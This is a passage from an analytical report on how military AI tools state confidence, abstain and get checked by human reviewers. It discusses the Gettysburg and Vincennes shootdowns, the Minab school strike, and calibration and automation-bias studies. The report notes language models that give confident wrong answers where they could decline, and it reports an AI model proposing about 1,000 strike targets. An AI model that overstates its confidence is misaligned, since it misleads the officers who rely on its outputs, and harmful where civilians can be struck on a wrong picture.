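where $y$ is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 100% earns 0.20 on average and stating 60% earns 0.36, the highest possible. The usual reward, $y$ alone, averages 0.60 whatever the stated confidence. The table gives the ECE after each kind of training.

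| Training | ECE on the trained task | ECE on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward that includes confidence | 0.03 | 0.21 |

On the trained task, even the ordinary reward lowered the calibration error, because the model was right more often while its stated confidence stayed near 100%. On other tasks, it made calibration worse. The new reward improved calibration on all tasks with almost no loss of accuracy, but the remaining calibration error was seven times as large on unfamiliar tasks as on the trained one.

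Armed forces can't look up how well calibrated the leading models are. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent models. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) surveyed the major releases since GPT-4, including several versions of the models behind ChatGPT and Grok, and found none either. An officer using Maven therefore has no published basis for assuming that answers given with 90% confidence are right nine times in ten.

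### Recalibration

The simplest remedy is to correct the model's stated confidence without changing the model itself. A developer collects cases with known answers that were not used in training, compares the model's stated confidence with how often it is right, and fits a curve that maps confidence to accuracy. If answers given with 90% confidence are right only 70% of the time, the software displays 70%. Temperature scaling does this by dividing the model's raw scores by a single constant before turning them into probabilities. Isotonic regression can fit any curve that never slopes downwards. *RadProPoser* (2025) uses isotonic regression to correct the confidence of a system that estimates people's posture from radar.

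Recalibration assumes that future cases will resemble the ones used to build the curve. In Simpson's test, a curve built from oblique views would probably have changed the confidence scores little, because the software did well on those views. A curve built from overhead views would have lowered a score of 90% to 25%, and no label would have passed the 80% threshold. That would have prevented bad decisions, but it would not have made the software better at recognising missiles.

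Measuring accuracy in every condition takes a lot of data. Even with 100 labelled images, a measured accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. Four viewing angles, three kinds of weather and three sensors make 36 combinations, which would need 3,600 images at 100 images each. MSTAR, a well-known public set of military radar images, has 3,671, according to *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (2025). Defense One noted that pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are hard to get and that researchers increasingly train on synthetic images instead. A curve fitted to synthetic images may not hold for real ones.

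Combat also makes it hard to keep the curve up to date. Often nobody learns what an object really was, and the objects that staff do identify may be the easy ones.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A separate program can warn that an input is unlike the training data. One common method records the numerical features that the network computes for its training images, then measures how far a new image's features are from the nearest recorded ones. The developer sets a distance limit that, for example, 95% of familiar images fall within. An image beyond the limit gets a warning instead of a label. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of radar target recognition, still lists such warnings among future directions.

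This might well have caught the overhead views in Simpson's test, but it works only if the cause of the error is visible in the features. A stale database entry looks like any other entry, and a planning request without a weather report may look like hundreds of earlier requests. The base-rate problem also applies. If 1 image in 100 is unfamiliar and the program has 95% sensitivity and specificity, 84% of its warnings are false, so staff may start to ignore them. At the start of a war, when sensors, weather and equipment may all be new at once, the program could correctly flag almost everything, which would leave the headquarters without a working tool.

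### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single label with a list of labels that includes the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It works with any model that gives a probability for each label.

1. The developer collects 99 cases with known identities that played no part in training.
2. For each case, the developer records the probability the model gave to the true identity.
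3. The developer sorts these probabilities from highest to lowest and takes the 90th. Suppose it is 0.30.
4. For each new object, the software lists every identity with a probability of at least 0.30.

If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, the probability the model gives its true identity is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. So even if the model's probabilities aren't calibrated, there is at least a 90% chance that this one is in the top 90 and the true identity is on the list.

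For the aircraft with a 55% chance of being hostile and a 45% chance of being a lost airliner, the list would contain both.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means the old and new cases could swap places without changing the statistics. Simpson's test broke this condition. If the developer had set the cut-off at 0.30 using oblique views, a wrong label given 90% confidence would have been alone on its list, since the other labels would have shared at most 10%. The "90%" lists would have contained the truth about 25% of the time. An opponent who changes equipment or tactics also breaks the condition.

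Even when conditions have not changed, 90% is an average over all cases. If fishing boats make up nine-tenths of the traffic, the lists could include the correct type for 95% of fishing boats but only 45% of other vessels. The developer can set a separate cut-off for each type of vessel, but needs enough examples of the rare types. The method is also harder to apply to a written course of action, because there is no fixed set of possible plans and often no single right one.

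### Permission to abstain

A tool that can answer "unknown" needs a threshold for doing so and a person or another sensor to take over the case. Models differ widely in how well they use this option. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models about bacterial species that didn't exist and explicitly allowed "NA" as an answer. The share of invented answers ranged from 0.5% to 92%, depending on the model. A misspelt unit name in an intelligence report would be a similar test.

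Not all of the newest models are good at declining questions they can't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% right and a net score of 67, which implies that about 12% of its answers were wrong. When it didn't get a question right, it gave a wrong answer more than half the time, while Gemini 4 Argon did so only 4% of the time. A low rate isn't enough by itself. A very small model, LFM3-1.7B, had a rate of 8%, presumably because it declined most questions.

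Models handle missing information, the cause of the foggy-airfield error, particularly badly. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that seven models trained to reason at length tended to do worse on questions with missing information, even though they often identified the gap early in their reasoning. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that training for reasoning made models worse at abstaining, and that carefully written instructions helped but didn't solve the problem.

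Software can also be used to make a model abstain. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. For GPT-5, this lowered the share of right answers from 49% to 42%, but raised the margin of right over wrong answers from 5 to 28 percentage points. The check relies on a model's errors varying from one attempt to the next. If both attempts use the same stale record, both may produce the same wrong answer.

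Abstention depends on staff having time to examine the cases the tool doesn't answer. Suppose a headquarters receives 200 reports an hour and its staff can examine 20. If the tool abstains on 10% of reports, they can examine all of those. If fog or damaged sensors push the rate to 50%, they receive 100 such reports an hour. They must then leave 80 unexamined or lower the tool's confidence threshold and accept answers it would have withheld.

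## How pressure turns a faulty picture into a wrong decision

When a headquarters has more doubtful cases than it can examine, it may treat some of them as settled. Confident misjudgement under pressure means acting on a wrong picture without the doubt the available evidence should have raised. The definition doesn't cover an officer who suspects an aircraft is friendly but fires because waiting seems more dangerous. It also doesn't cover a crew that had no reason for doubt because its sources all agreed on the same wrong answer.

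A fact can be available to a navy without reaching the officer who has to decide. In December 2024 a US cruiser shot down a jet from its own carrier, and in February 2026 a missile, almost certainly American, hit a primary school in Iran. In both cases, someone on the American side apparently had information that could have prevented the mistake. Nobody has shown that an AI model made either error, but the cases are relevant because people acted on a picture drawn from many sensors and databases, which is also what Maven and similar tools give their users.

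### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

The cruiser USS Gettysburg directed air and missile defence for the ships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The group had come to the Red Sea to fight the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement in Yemen. Most of what is known about the shootdown comes from the Navy's 152-page investigation, released with heavy redactions in December 2025, so this case depends much less on unnamed sources than the school strike does.

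On 21 December, the carrier's aircraft attacked Houthi positions, and the Houthis responded sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. In *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment*, Fabey reports that the carrier group then spent several hours defending itself against cruise missiles and drones. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* quotes a US official saying the group shot down two of each.

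Late that evening, two F/A-18 Super Hornets were returning to the carrier. One was a tanker that had just refuelled the other, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The cruiser's crew mistook them for Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles and fired a missile at each between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. GMT. The tanker's crew of two ejected just before the missile hit and survived. The other missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third Super Hornet but didn't fire, Marine Corps Times reports.

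The jets had equipment that should have identified them. The Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies (2026), an Indian think tank, points out that everyone involved had Link 16 and Mode 5, a military form of IFF. But Link 16 had been unreliable for weeks and went down that evening from about six until just after nine. The cruiser's IFF sometimes displayed old data and sometimes didn't display Mode 5 replies. The software also sometimes failed to match IFF data with tracks from the network through which ships pool their radar measurements. Because of this association error, an aircraft could answer correctly while its track on the screen still had no identity.

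Other sensors that might have helped were also limited. The cruiser's crew had reduced the main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored full coverage only shortly before firing. The early-warning aircraft overhead had radar trouble.

The cruiser's crew also lacked information that other people had. While the jets were returning, the shift changed in the cruiser's combat information center, the room where the crew monitors sensors and directs weapons. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the incoming operators didn't know about the IFF malfunction. The cruiser had sailed with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had taken no part in planning the attack. The carrier's air wing had written an air-defence plan for the night but hadn't sent it to every unit. The cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators he was surprised when commanders switched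 strike jets to air defence. By the end of the mission, observers on the Gettysburg believed that every friendly aircraft had landed.

The cruiser's crew therefore had two approaching objects labelled "unknown", a fair label given what the ship's equipment could establish. The mistake was concluding that they were missiles. According to Marine Corps Times, investigators attributed it partly to "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working properly. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that the investigators also found an over-reliance on the accuracy of information from the ship's technology.

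### Five minutes without an order

The report mentions "multiple data points" that should have shown the jets were friendly. At 11:25, elsewhere in the strike group, the group's legal officer noticed blue tracks, the colour for friendly forces, on what others had identified as a cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." TWZ reports that the cruiser's crew ignored or didn't hear calls to cease fire. For almost five minutes after the first report of firing, the battle watch captain gave no order to cancel the engagement or hold fire.

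That delay does not explain the shootdown, because both missiles left the ship within about a minute, and even an order after two minutes would have been too late for either jet. The five minutes mattered for the third jet, and they show how slowly a staff can act on information that contradicts its picture, even when it comes from its own pilots. Investigators still concluded that the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the shot at the second jet, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*.

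Lack of time doesn't explain the case well either. The investigation found that watchstanders across the group had "sufficient information and the time required" to prevent the shootdown. That finding probably refers to the whole evening rather than the last minute. Well before the jets approached, someone could have briefed the new shift on the IFF faults or counted the aircraft still in the air.

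Investigators accepted that "physiological and psychological factors" may have made it harder for the sailors in the combat information center to understand what was happening. But U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists the causes as too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior seems to be making a mistake. Investigators called the captain's decision to fire neither reasonable nor prudent. Vice Adm. George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the group's total accumulated risk. On this account, the attack that night put pressure on a crew whose equipment and teamwork had been weak for weeks.

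Nothing in the published accounts suggests that a machine-learning model was involved. The cruiser's combat system, Aegis, is highly automated, and the problems Navy officials described were faults in its code. One official said the IFF problem affected ships "across the board", and the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis since the shootdown. It is unclear from the accounts whether software or a sailor first classified the jets as missiles.

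### How a missing reply becomes evidence

Expectation and faulty equipment make each other worse, and Bayes' rule shows by how much. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a friendly jet's reply is missing from a ship's screen 5% of the time when the ship's IFF works and 50% of the time when it is faulty. A missile never replies. A missing reply then multiplies the odds that the contact is a missile rather than a friendly jet by 20 if the IFF works, but only by 2 if it is faulty.

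| Chance of a missile before the query | Chance after no reply, if the crew thinks the IFF works | Chance after no reply, if the crew knows the IFF is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 18% |
| 50% | 95% | 67% |

If letting a missile through is four times as bad as shooting down a friendly jet, the crew should fire when the chance of a missile is above 20%. On a quiet night, when that chance starts at 10%, knowing about the fault changes the decision, because a crew that knows would put the chance at 18% and a crew that doesn't would put it at 69%. After several hours of real missiles, a crew might reasonably start at 50%, and it would then fire whether or not it knew about the fault. A warning about the IFF might therefore not have saved the jets by itself. The crew also needed to know that friendly aircraft were still in the air, since a crew that thinks they have all landed starts well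 above 50%.

A second silent system makes the problem worse. Link 16 normally carries each participant's own report of its position and identity, and the investigation lists a fault in that function too. In the example, a crew that trusts both systems and hears nothing from either multiplies the odds by 20 twice, raising the chance of a missile from 10% to 98%. A crew that knows both are faulty raises it only to 31%. Faults in the ship's own equipment could explain both silences, even though they look like separate pieces of evidence about the aircraft.

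For this reason, a display should distinguish "no reply" from "no reply, and the receiver has been failing since six o'clock". Newer fusion software needs the same distinction, because it may receive a missing reply as an empty field with no record of why it is empty. Telling the crew about the fault at each shift change would give them the same information without new software, if someone remembers to do it.

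Expectation can also mislead people when no equipment is broken. Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *Lessons from the Red Sea* (2024), which predates the Navy's findings, compares the Gettysburg case with Scott Snook's account, in *Friendly Fire*, of the 1994 shootdown of two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, which killed 26 people. The American F-15 pilots who fired were predisposed to see unknown aircraft as enemies, so a brief look seemed to confirm what they already believed.

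Training can't simply remove such expectations, because the same readiness to see an incoming missile presumably helped the Truman group shoot down the real ones. A crew that starts every case without expectations will react more slowly to a real threat, and an anti-ship missile leaves little time.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

Correct data on a crew's screens may not be enough to prevent a wrong decision, as the case of the cruiser USS Vincennes shows. On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, the ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy's investigation, under Rear Adm. William Fogarty, compared what the crew had reported with the data recorded by the ship's Aegis system.

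The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily inside a civilian air corridor and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. They had about seven minutes between the airliner's take-off and the missile launch. The equipment gave one misleading cue. An operator briefly read a military IFF code, probably because the receiver was still set to the airport the airliner had left, where military aircraft were also based. Some of the crew then unconsciously interpreted new information to fit the idea of an attack, which the investigation called "scenario fulfillment".

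The crew of the cruiser Gettysburg trusted its identification systems too much, while the crew of the cruiser Vincennes reported the opposite of what the altitude data on their own system showed. A general instruction to rely less on the machine would have helped the Gettysburg but, if anything, made the Vincennes worse, and an instruction to rely on it more would have had the reverse effect. Both crews lacked a way to tell which information was sound at that moment. On the Vincennes, asking someone to read out the altitude twice, a few seconds apart, might have been enough to catch the error.

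### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in the south of the country. Just Security's legal analysis *When Intelligence Fails* describes three missiles striking the compound in rapid succession while 170 to 264 students were present.

Counts of the dead vary, partly because they cover different groups:

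- More than 100 schoolchildren, according to the research group Airwars, which recorded the victims' names and ages (Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*).
- An estimated 120 children, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an article based on reporting by the Los Angeles Times.
- Over 150 civilians, most of them children, in a letter to the defence secretary from the Office of Senator Kaine.
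- At least 165 schoolchildren, teachers and parents, according to Just Security.
- At least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials whom Air Force Times cites.
- 168 children and 14 adults, according to Iranian state media. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report, passes on this count without confirming it.

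The number 168 appears as both the total and the number of children, so one count may be a garbled version of the other.

Public evidence shows how out of date the target record was. According to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times, the building stood inside the perimeter of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. The school had its own website and was active on social media.

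The evidence for American responsibility is strong, but no official findings have been published. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible and pointed to outdated targeting data. A US official and another person familiar with the targeting gave a similar account to The Washington Post (2026), which described the cause as probably an intelligence error on the target list. In July, AP (2026) noted that the Trump administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported the same month that members of Congress were calling for publication. In October, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the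 nearly finished document would be published after the 3 November elections at the earliest.

### Two warnings that didn't stop the strike

Everything known about how the record survived comes from press reports, many based on unnamed sources. According to the Los Angeles Times, an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool. That tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the entry.

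The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late, and the GAO had already described long-standing deficiencies in the system in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. Old records were also a known problem. In the mid-2010s, some of the target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

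The reviews may have made the record seem more reliable than it was. If each reviewer looked at the same entry and the same images, treating their agreement as extra support meant counting the same evidence more than once. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the images were seven years old. If so, they date from about 2019 and already showed the wall, so the outdated part of the record was its label rather than its images.

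CNN's sources described a different warning, in which the military's databases flagged intelligence about possible targets in Iran as severely out of date. They said senior commanders bypassed the flags and approved the strikes. Two of the sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to provide targets at the start of the war. According to The New Arab's summary of CNN's reporting, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the alerts were part of the platform staff use to develop targets, and analysts couldn't update everything before the strikes began.

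The reports are compatible, and if both are accurate, commanders saw the flag but not the analyst's note. The note recorded that this particular site had changed, whereas the flag recorded only that nobody had checked the entry for a long time. Many other entries probably had the same flag.

Even a flag that gives only a record's age should raise serious doubt. If 2% of buildings change their use each year, a ten-year-old record has an 18% chance of being wrong, though few of the changed buildings would have become schools. A user may trust an old record with no correction attached, assuming that someone would have reported a change. At Minab, someone had reported the change, but in a tool that the database couldn't read.

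### What is known about AI in the Minab strike

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials have said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets in Iran and help choose weapons. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude, then part of Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. The New York Times reported that investigators had looked into whether AI models or data-crunching programs were to blame.

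No public finding establishes whether humans or AI were to blame for the deadly school strike in Iran. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign who blame humans. These sources may well be right, but most outsiders can't check what they know. Lawfare argues that the real problem is a deeply flawed process for choosing targets, with or without AI.

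Maven could also have been involved without making an error. If it ranked the building highly because the database listed it as a naval facility, it correctly processed a false record, like the planning tool that proposed a launch from a fogbound airfield because its briefing listed the airfield as open. It would be more of an AI error if Maven had access to the 2019 note or to newer images and left them out. Or the building may have come from a list that people drew up years earlier without Maven. Finding out which of these happened would require the software's logs, which the Pentagon hasn't made public.

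### Does pressure explain Minab?

CNN's sources give the best evidence that pressure turns a faulty picture into a wrong decision. Commanders wanted many targets quickly, and The Decoder cites a Wall Street Journal report of more than 3,000 targets hit in the first days of the war. If staff must approve hundreds of targets a day, rechecking an old record is an obvious step to drop, because the record already looks complete.

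But the record had been wrong for about ten years, and the analyst's note was almost seven years old. For most of that time there was no war with Iran and no rush. An unnamed US official told CNN that the failures behind the strike went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. The official was explaining why the investigation was taking so long, so the claim may be partly an excuse, but it fits the rest of the evidence.

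Even a rushed staff would have had no reason to put the school on the list if the record had been accurate. Without the rush, someone might have followed up on the flag, although several reviews in calmer years hadn't corrected the entry. A check just before a strike may be more careful than a routine review, so more time could still have saved the school. On this evidence, pressure explains at most why the last check failed, not why the school's safety depended on that check.

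The pressure also came from a different source. The Houthis chose when to fire missiles at the Gettysburg's crew, whereas the United States and Israel chose when to begin their campaign. That matters because a few people can do the checking if they start early. Suppose a list has 1,000 old records and an analyst needs two hours to compare each with new images. One analyst working 40 hours a week would finish in 50 weeks. If the work begins two days before the war, 50 analysts on 12-hour shifts can check only 600 records, so a wrong record has a 40% chance of going unchecked. Real lists may be longer and real checks slower, but starting early would still help.

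Even the late start would be less dangerous if the analysts chose the right 600. They could begin with the oldest records and the buildings closest to homes, schools or hospitals. The Minab school, with a record about ten years old and a wall between it and the base, would probably have come near the top of that list.

The military had procedures for such checks. The New York Times reports that when the Defense Intelligence Agency's targeting data is old, intelligence officers are expected to verify the target with images or data from a sister agency. An optional further step, called target vetting, tests the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. US Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but it isn't clear whether anyone ordered vetting.

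The Pentagon had also reduced its capacity to check targets well before February. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut by 90% the teams that work to prevent civilian harm. These teams help commanders confirm that targets are military and help draw up lists of places not to strike, including schools. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for it. He saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. Such teams exist to catch mistakes like the one in this record, though nobody has shown that a larger team would have caught it.

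Sarah Yager of Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that the findings "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake", because the law requires armed forces to take all feasible precautions to avoid harming civilians. More precautions are feasible in a year than in two days, so a commander who controls the start date will find it harder to argue that there was no time to check.

Since the strike, secrecy may have slowed the correction of other records. CNN's sources said Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned in interviews, although it could have helped commanders who were still choosing targets. They also said that by early July nobody had ordered the last stage of the usual damage assessment, a review of all the relevant intelligence. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage. The Navy faced a similar complaint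 after the Gettysburg shootdown. The tanker's pilot shared an account with squadron mates, which a third party posted on social media, and investigators found that the aircrew were upset that nobody was acting to prevent a repeat. But the officer who led that investigation recommended sending the report to dozens of units.

Some targeting specialists want software to compare target records with public sources such as Google Maps and send any conflict to a person. This check could well have flagged a school that had its own website, and it could run on every record each night, long before anyone is in a hurry. But it would only produce another warning, and if CNN's sources are right, commanders had already bypassed warnings about old data. In that case, the check would protect a school only if the system blocked the target's release until a named person had resolved the conflict.

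## Whether a human reviewer would catch the errors

The usual safeguard against errors by military AI is a rule that a person must approve every target or plan. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in a March 2026 post that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026, *Beyond Targeting*). Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* describes several layers of review: analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers examine the case, and Army doctrine leaves the final approval to the commander.

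These statements cover who has authority, but not how often that person notices a mistake. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, doubts that people can catch every error by double-checking. In the institute's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military*, she says that having a human in the loop "is not always a meaningful mitigation".

No safeguard catches everything, so the useful question is whether review catches enough. The claim that a human in the loop makes subtle errors acceptable depends on five premises:

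1. The reviewer has time to check the output.
2. The reviewer has the expertise to recognise what is wrong with it.
3. The reviewer sees evidence that doesn't come from the tool.
4. The reviewer judges the output without undue deference.
5. The reviewer is free to refuse it.

An error can get through if any one of the five premises fails. If each held independently in 90% of cases, all five would hold in only 59%. In practice they probably fail together, because a rushed reviewer is also less likely to phone an airfield or argue with a superior. That raises the share of cases in which all five hold, but it concentrates the failures in the busiest hours.

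### Time

Henley reported that two vendors' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour during the DASH-2 trial. At 30 seconds per solution, reading one tool's output would take 50 person-hours, so 50 people would have to read continuously to keep up. A reviewer can read a plan in 30 seconds but can rarely find a subtle error in it that quickly. If each check involves a call to an airfield or a forecaster and takes ten minutes, the total rises to 1,000 person-hours.

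A sensible headquarters would not review plans this way. The solutions covered only about 20 problems, and Col. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the software could rank the solutions by the commander's intent and the evolving situation. One person could read the top three for each problem in half an hour. It would be better to spend ten minutes on each problem checking facts that many plans share, such as the cloud cover and which airfields are open. Four people could do that within the hour. Reading more plans for each problem would add little if they all depend on the same missing fact.

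Harper reported 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. Checking each one for half an hour would take 15 people working 12-hour shifts, which a large armed force can provide.

More staff can't shorten each check, however. Stanley (2026) told the House Armed Services Committee that Maven and a related data platform had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Reviewers still have time for a proper check if the "seconds" cover only the software's part of the work, but not if they include the review.

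Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out that AI processes information faster than any human team, which shortens decision cycles. Making reviewers wait a few seconds before approving would stop reflexive clicks, but nobody can check a ten-year-old building record in that time. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) asks for speed and scale to stay "within the cognitive capacities of users". A limit on how many cases one person may approve in an hour would come closer to meeting that standard than a minimum wait.

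### Expertise

Henley reported that judges found 48% of the human plans for DASH-3's unfamiliar problems viable, compared with 97% of the best tool's plans. People who often get a kind of problem wrong may not spot a tool's rare mistakes on it.

But finding a flaw in a plan is often easier than writing a good plan. An officer who couldn't design a refuelling schedule may still notice that an aircraft has to fly further than its fuel allows. The trial's expert judges separated workable plans from unworkable ones, which suggests that suitable people with enough time can do this. The number of flaws they missed is unknown.

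No one person knows the weather, the ships and the law equally well, so review by several specialists is better than review by one, provided they check different things. A lawyer may correctly conclude that striking a naval facility is lawful, but if an analyst copied the label "naval facility" from an old database, the lawyer's approval adds no evidence that the label is right.

### Independent evidence

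Suppose a database wrongly lists the northern airfield as open. The planning tool proposes a launch from there, and a careful reviewer opens the same database and reads "open". To this reviewer, the faulty plan looks exactly like a sound one. Whenever everything the reviewer can see is the same for right and wrong plans,

$$P(\text{reject}\mid\text{wrong}) = P(\text{reject}\mid\text{right}).$$

When a flawed plan looks the same as a sound one, a stricter reviewer rejects more of both. A reviewer who rejects 10% of such plans stops 10% of the flawed ones, but also 10% of the sound ones. Extra time, seniority or suspicion helps only if it leads the reviewer to information from outside the plan. The argument for keeping a human in the loop is therefore weakest for subtle errors, many of which can't be detected from the plan alone.

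The fact could come from a fresh image, a sensor that didn't contribute to the track, a public map or a pilot who has just landed in the fog. Such sources may become harder to reach as systems like Maven replace separate tools with a single screen. At Minab, staff reportedly reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry. Khlaaf also points to models that draw on thousands of data points. A reviewer could trace only a few of these by hand.

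A tool's explanation of its output isn't independent evidence that the output is right. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026), a study of AI systems that review computer code, summarises earlier research in which explanations made people rely on AI too much. But explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the output was easy compared with doing the task alone. By that standard, "airfield open, according to the midnight status report" is more useful than three fluent paragraphs on why the northern airfield suits the commander's intent, because it tells the reviewer what to check.

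### Undue deference

Automation bias leads people either to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to overlook something because the tool raised no alarm (an error of omission). The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's output even though it is accurate enough that they should follow it.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) provides the most direct military evidence. It reports an online experiment from May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. The comparison group was 702 members of the public who had done the same task in 2022, all of whom were 25 or younger and had attended university.

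Participants judged whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or to an adversary, using the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft, with either 10 or 7 seconds for each and part of the picture obscured. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could keep or change their answer. The recommendation came from either an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst, described either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still in testing. Whether the recommendation was right varied at random.

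| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Trials with AI advice in the main analysis | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, share of those trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected right advice, share of those trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the trials in the analysis, including those with right advice. The last row is a better guide to what happens when a tool makes a mistake, because it comes from a statistical model of only the trials with wrong advice. The model adjusts for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. By either measure, cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice.

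The 44.4% is harder to interpret. Participants counted as following advice only if they changed their answer, and the paper describes keeping only trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer. But 236 cadets each completed five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions gave AI advice, which makes about 524 trials before filtering. The analysis has almost exactly that number, though the filter should have removed roughly half. It therefore seems to include cadets who were right at first, got advice that agreed with them and had no reason to change. If so, they were counted as rejecting correct advice, and algorithm aversion was less common than 44%. Kahn and colleagues also caution that their measure can't separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own first answer.

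Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source was described as extensively tested, and whether the source was human or AI made little difference. The description had little effect on members of the public. Paying attention to testing is a good habit, but in this experiment the source described as extensively tested was wrong as often as the other.

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training explains the cadets' advantage, but say they can't prove it. The cadets had volunteered (236 of the 529 who received the invitation), knew more about AI and did the task three years later than the public. They were also much better at recognising the aircraft. The public's practice scores averaged 52%, which is close to guessing when there are two possible answers, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The adjustment for practice scores should remove some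 of that difference, but perhaps not all.

More importantly, the experiment tested visible errors. The main analysis covers only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture and a guide to the three features, so the evidence against any wrong advice was on the screen. An officer looking at a stale database entry has no such picture. The harder rounds, some of which hid one feature completely, came closer to that situation, but the researchers left them out of this analysis because participants couldn't always verify the advice. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, such as failing to notice that a plan never mentions cloud. The results therefore support the premise about deference for trained people who have good evidence in front of them, but they don't show how often such people would catch a subtle error.

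### What makes deference better or worse

The public sample came from an earlier study by Horowitz and Kahn (2024), who gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia (only city residents in the last two). Automation bias followed a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. People with more background in AI were better calibrated. If the same holds for armed forces, a short introductory course could make reviewers rely on AI more than they should, and only longer training would correct it.

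Reviewers in a headquarters are often in a hurry, and the research on time pressure is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate in view. In each round, half the images had a 10-second countdown.

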